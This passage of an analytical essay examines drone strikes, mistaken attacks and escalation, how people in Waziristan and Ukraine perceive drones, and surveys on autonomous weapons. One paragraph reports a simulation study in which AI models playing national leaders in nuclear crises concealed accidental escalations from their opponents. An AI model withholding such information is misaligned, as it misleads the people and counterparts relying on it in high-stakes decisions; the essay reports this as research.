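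In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without hurting anyone. The Indian defence ministry at first blamed a "technical malfunction". Pakistan considered this explanation too simple and asked for a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. Five months later India held three air force officers responsible and dismissed them for failing to follow procedures.

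Governments may also mistake an accident for deliberate aggression. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. When an accident made a model's action more severe than it had intended, no model told its opponent, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. These simulations are not evidence about governments, but the paper also cites historical research that found the same error in real crises.

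### No one aboard and no one choosing the target

Nobody was aboard the drones in these incidents, but that does not mean nobody chose their targets. American operators fired the missiles at Soleimani, and remote crews fly Global Hawks and Predators. Nothing reported about the dock, the cargo ship or Benghazi suggests that software picked the target. In Poland, the dispute was over whether people had sent the drones there or jamming had diverted them. These cases, like Lin-Greenberg's games, therefore provide a good deal of evidence about uncrewed aircraft but almost none about autonomous weapons.

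Israel's response to an Iranian drone in 2018 shows that the lack of a crew does little by itself to determine how a government reacts. Israel shot the drone down in its own airspace and then struck 12 related targets in Syria, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. This doesn't contradict the wargames, since Israel was responding to an intrusion and had not lost a drone. Israel blamed people for sending the drone, and presumably would have done so even if software had been steering it.

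*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that provides the closest evidence on autonomy. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. If other governments read that choice as a threat, they are unlikely to accept the system's autonomy later as an excuse. However, RAND called its report exploratory, and the game did not test whether the victim of a strike reacts differently when software has chosen the target.

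Opinion surveys have mostly measured whether people want their own side to use autonomous weapons, not how they would respond if someone else's weapon hit them. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, existing experiments focus almost entirely on Americans and often describe attacks on terrorists.

Researchers could test this with the lorry example by telling officials from the neutral country that a foreign aircraft had killed the driver by mistake. They could vary whether the aircraft had a crew and whether a person or software had picked out the lorry, while keeping the death, the apology and the offer of compensation the same. The officials might be calmer if software had made the choice, because no one had looked at the lorry and decided to fire. They might equally be angrier that a foreign army had sent a weapon near their border without anyone to check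 its targets.

The attacking government may have reasons not to blame the software. If it said the drone had picked the lorry by itself, it would be admitting that it had launched a weapon it could not control, and the neutral country would want to know how many more were flying near the border.

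## What drones mean to the people who live under them

Governments decide how to respond to a drone strike, but the people under the drone have their own view of what is happening to them. Johnson and Verdicchio say that drones mean different things in different cultures, and cite *The Thistle and the Drone* (2013) by Akbar Ahmed, a Pakistani anthropologist and former diplomat. This claim is separate from the one about governments and acts of war, since a village may think it is at war while its government treats the strikes as a diplomatic problem.

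### Honour and revenge in Ahmed's book

The thistle comes from Tolstoy's novella *Hadji Murad*, in which a thistle that is painfully hard to pick stands for the Caucasus tribes that fought the Russian army. Ahmed applies the image to Muslim tribes with strong codes of honour and revenge. In *The Thistle and the Drone*, as summarised by Brookings, he argues that the United States uses drones almost exclusively against such tribes. Many had resisted their central governments for decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, those governments allied with the United States, which mistook the tribes' retaliation for global jihad and helped escalate old local conflicts.

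Ahmed thinks drones are especially offensive to people with such a code. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he writes that tribesmen found drone warfare dishonourable and close to sacrilege, because they believed only God may watch people unseen and kill them without warning or trial.

The book uses forty case studies, from Morocco to the southern Philippines, and Ahmed's experience as the government's administrator in Waziristan, the region on the Afghan border where most American strikes in Pakistan took place. But he worked there in the late 1970s, long before armed drones flew over it, so his experience is better evidence about the code than about how people reacted to drones.

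Reviewers mostly admired the material on Pakistan and disagreed about the rest. Dawn's review, *The Thistle and the Drone* (2013), praised the research but found some passages self-indulgent. Quainton, a retired American ambassador, thought Ahmed exaggerated, was nostalgic about tribal life, and blamed America too much, and he particularly disliked a comparison with the Holocaust (*Global War Gone Wrong*, 2013). Akins, Ahmed's senior researcher, replied that the comparison was a warning and that the book also blames central governments and militants (*Global War Gone Wrong*, 2013).

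Akins also wrote that the book "is not about the drone" and that the drone is a metaphor for the whole war on terror. This answers Quainton, but it makes the book weaker support for Johnson and Verdicchio, who need evidence about drones.

Ahmed counts 18 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September as Yemeni tribesmen acting on tribal codes. Malise Ruthven, in The New York Review of Books, accepts that honour and revenge contribute to terrorism, but thinks Ahmed neglects the ideas and organisation with which al-Qaeda turned local grievances against a distant country. The hijackers' leader was an Egyptian architect with no tribal pedigree. Ahmed's count is also doubtful, since one of the pilots came from Lebanon.

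### What people in the tribal areas told researchers

*Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, draws on interviews with more than 130 people. Of these, 69 had witnessed drone strikes or surveillance, survived a strike, or had a relative killed or injured in one. They described drones circling day and night. People stayed away from funerals and from the councils of elders that settle disputes. They were afraid to help the wounded because drones sometimes struck the same place twice. Some parents kept their children home from school.

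The way the CIA chose targets made some of these fears reasonable. The Japan Times' *U.S. keeps Pakistani officials in loop on drone strikes* (2013), a Washington Post report based on leaked files, describes "signature strikes", in which the agency targeted people for their behaviour without being able to identify them. In January 2010 it struck a gathering of 17 men at a suspected training camp after watching them spar, run and do push-ups. In other cases it relied on how much deference people showed a man when he arrived. The people who approved these attacks were matching behaviour to a pattern, much as the lorry drone matches shapes. It was therefore sensible to stay away from meetings, since attending one could make someone look like a militant.

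The interviews are good evidence of what drones did to those 69 people, but not of how common such experiences were. A British charity, Reprieve, had suggested the study. A Pakistani legal charity that represents victims arranged most of these interviews, and nine of the 69 people were its clients. Almost all the interviewees were men, because women could rarely make the dangerous journey out of Waziristan.

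The political scientist Aqil Shah heard something very different in 147 interviews with adults from North Waziristan in 2015. He reports in Dawn's *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth* that 79% endorsed the drones, 64% thought they hit militants accurately, and 56% thought they rarely killed anyone else. Most also believed that the drones had broken the Taliban, and Shah cites other researchers who found that locals preferred drones to the Pakistani army's more destructive offensives. Yet almost a quarter said that drones harmed people psychologically. People who endorsed the drones may therefore have meant that the alternatives were worse.

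Shah did not choose his interviewees at random either. They included tribal elders, journalists, lawyers, businessmen and party members. The Taliban had murdered hundreds of tribal leaders and others as suspected spies, so the elders had an unusually strong reason to welcome attacks on the Taliban. Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, adds that the fighting had displaced the people Shah interviewed, even though Shah criticises another survey partly because so many residents were displaced.

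Butt sets Shah's findings against four surveys of the tribal areas. The American think tank New America carried out one, the Pakistani organisation CAMP two, and the researcher Farooq Yousaf one. Butt also cites the Pew Research Center's national polls:

| Survey | For drone strikes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal areas, New America, 2010 | 22% | 76% |
| Tribal areas, CAMP, 2010 | 29% | 59% |
| Tribal areas, CAMP, 2011 | 6% | 63% |
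| Tribal areas, Yousaf, 2017 | 27% | 69% |
| All Pakistan, Pew, 2014 | 3% | 66% |

Most people in the tribal areas probably opposed the strikes, but in three of these four surveys the minority in favour was much larger than in the country as a whole. Shah also points out that in CAMP's 2011 survey support was highest in North Waziristan, where the CIA carried out most of its strikes. This counts against Ahmed's explanation, because if tribal honour explained the hatred of drones, the tribesmen under the most drones should have hated them most. Unlike people in Lahore, who could compare the strikes with no strikes at all, people in North Waziristan had to compare them with the Taliban and the army. But we should not rely heavily on any of these figures, since people who feared the Taliban, the army and the intelligence services had reason to be careful what they told a stranger.

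### Did the strikes create militants?

*Living Under Drones* concludes that the strikes helped armed groups to recruit. But *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (Shah 2018) finds that they had little effect on recruitment in Pakistan or internationally. According to Butt, Shah relies partly on security officials and other experts, who said that recruits joined over sectarian, ethnic, class and local disputes. In the 2015 interviews, fewer than 15% of people agreed that relatives of the dead took revenge by joining militants. Elders told Shah that militants followed a jihadist creed rather than Pashtun custom. If revenge were the motive, they said, it should have turned people against the Taliban.

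But interviewing residents is a poor way to find the few who seek revenge. Suppose the strikes killed 3,000 people, each with ten close male relatives, and only 1% of those relatives joined a militant group. That would be 300 recruits, which is a lot for an insurgency, yet 147 interviews would probably not include any of them.

Statistics on attacks avoid this problem but measure something different. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi studied Pakistan from 2007 to 2011 and found that drone strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks. They said their data could not show whether recruitment had risen. A group could gain recruits and still carry out fewer attacks if drones had killed its bomb-makers.

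Butt mainly objects that Shah counts something as "blowback" only if the strikes create more terrorists than they remove. This leaves out other harms, such as the Taliban torturing and murdering elders they accused of guiding the drones. Butt also discusses Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 and in court cited both drone strikes and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have become a terrorist without drones. Nobody can test that, but Shahzad's own account is some evidence against it. Tahir and Ahmad reject the assumptions behind Shah's argument more generally. Shah replied in Warscapes that he had set out only to test the common claim that civilian deaths drive people into terrorist groups.

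The strikes' effect on opinion of the United States is also hard to isolate. Butt notes that the share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view rose from 68% in 2010, when strikes peaked, to 80% in 2012, and fell to 59% in 2014, when strikes were much rarer. But strikes were already declining by 2012. In 2011 American forces had also killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling its government, and a NATO air attack had killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. Drones probably made many Pakistanis angrier at the United States, but there is much less evidence that they turned many of them into militants.

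### Pride in drones in Ukraine

Ukrainians have donated money for drones. In June 2022 the television presenter Serhiy Prytula asked the public for money to buy three Turkish Bayraktar attack drones, and people gave about 600 million hryvnias, or $20 million, in three days. The manufacturer then donated the drones, so Prytula's foundation spent money on satellite images instead. A song praising the Bayraktar had been popular since the first weeks of the Russian invasion. The government launched its own fundraising campaign, the Army of Drones, in July 2022, and in 2024 it made uncrewed systems a separate branch of the armed forces.

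Ukrainians who admire drones are thinking of their own, while Pakistanis who despise them are thinking of someone else's, so the contrast doesn't show that the two cultures view drones differently. Ukrainians live under hostile drones too. In Kherson, Russian operators have chased civilians through the streets with small drones, and a United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity. Pakistan has also been proud of a drone of its own. In September 2015, its army announced that the Pakistani-made Burraq had killed three militants in North Waziristan in its first strike.

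So what a drone means to people seems to depend a good deal on who sent it and whom it is meant to hit. Culture may still matter, but to show this, researchers would have to compare people in similar positions, such as residents of Kherson and of North Waziristan.

### Nine countries compared

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, did put the same questions to people in different countries. In early 2026 they surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, who rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The average ratings were:

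| Country | Autonomous defence system | All six uses | Belief that AI benefits society |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.61 | 4.37 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.83 | 4.25 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.79 | 4.11 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.88 | 4.55 |
| France | 4.42 | 4.97 | 4.25 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.15 | 4.69 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.39 | 5.24 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.30 | 5.00 |

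The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support. A typical country's average was about 0.3 points from the overall average, while a typical person was about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Two Germans chosen at random would usually differ more in their support than the average German and the average Taiwanese do.

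Jungherr and colleagues found that individual attitudes and characteristics accounted for about half of the variation in support between countries. The strongest predictor was how good people thought AI was for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support. China scored 1.13 points higher than Finland on the scale, which would predict about 0.5 points more support, and the actual gap was 0.6. Willingness to use military force was the second strongest predictor. Distrust of Russia went with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but not in every country. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing people's view of AI would change their view of weapons.

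People in Taiwan agreed, with an average score of 5.71 out of 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet they gave the autonomous system its highest rating. They may have imagined it destroying invading ships or missiles. The question was about a system that defends against an enemy, and people didn't have to imagine being mistaken for one.

The survey therefore casts doubt on the idea that each nation has its own view of military AI, but it can't explain the difference between Pakistan and Ukraine. It included neither country, and most of its respondents have never had a hostile drone over their homes.

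### Feeling at war when no government says so

In March 2013 hundreds of tribesmen from Waziristan protested in Peshawar against what they called the genocide of innocent people. Shahzad, an American citizen, told the judge, "It's a war, and in war, they kill people." Yet Pakistan and the United States were officially allies. Official language also differed from people's experience in Ukraine, where the government called the fighting in the east an "anti-terrorist operation" from 2014 to 2018, although people there were living through artillery bombardments.

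To explain why people flee, stop going to funerals or want revenge, we need to know whether they feel they are at war. But that feeling does not let them claim self-defence or call on allies, as a state can. A population's fear or anger is therefore not enough to make a drone strike an "act of war" in Johnson and Verdicchio's sense, unless the population can get its government, or someone else with authority, to adopt its view.

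Senior Pakistani officials seem to have privately endorsed the drone campaign for years while denouncing it in public, according to a Japan Times report on leaked files covering at least 65 strikes. The CIA's deputy director regularly briefed Pakistan's ambassador in Washington. One entry from 2010 describes a strike "at the request of your government", and another mentions joint targeting with Pakistani intelligence. A table for the first half of 2011 lists zero civilian casualties, although *Living Under Drones* reports that a strike that March killed some 40 people at a meeting of tribal elders.

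Truthout's *Pakistan drone story ignored military opposition to strikes* criticizes the Post for leaving out the Pakistani military's opposition and a request for a veto over targets. It suggests that CIA officials may have leaked the files to stop President Obama from winding down the campaign. Both accounts could be partly right, since some officials may have agreed to strikes that others opposed. In 2010, Pakistan's foreign ministry told its embassy to refuse visas to 36 Americans it suspected of working for the CIA.

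Consent matters legally because a state that validly consents to a strike on its territory can't complain that the strike violated its sovereignty. If Pakistan consented, the United States was not attacking Pakistan. But the government could not consent to the unlawful killing of its citizens, and its consent did not make the drones less frightening. In the lorry case, if the neutral government had secretly let the drones cross its border, it could hardly claim that the strike was an armed attack, even if everyone in the driver's village thought it was.

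### When popular meaning changes what officials do

Public anger did not stop the American drone campaign in Pakistan at its height in 2010, when the CIA carried out 117 strikes. In May 2013 a court in Peshawar ruled the strikes illegal and told the government to stop them, but they continued, and that October Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif was still asking Obama to end them. In Yemen, parliament voted for a ban in December 2013, days after a strike on a wedding convoy killed about a dozen people. The vote was not binding, and strikes continued there too.

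Protesters had more success when they controlled something the United States needed. In November 2013, after a drone killed the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, supporters of the politician Imran Khan began blocking NATO's supply lorries in the province his party governed. The American military soon suspended shipments on that route. The drone strikes then stopped for almost six months, but American officials attributed this to a request from Pakistan's government, which was trying to negotiate with the Taliban. Khan's opposition to drones also helped make him popular. By the time he became prime minister in 2018, the strikes had almost ended.

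Public feeling had a more direct effect in Ukraine because people gave the army drones and the money to buy them, and the government wanted both. The residents of Waziristan knew the most about living under American drones, but they were among the Pakistanis least able to change their government's policy on them. Pakistan ruled the tribal areas under special regulations inherited from the British, and political parties could not legally operate there until 2011.
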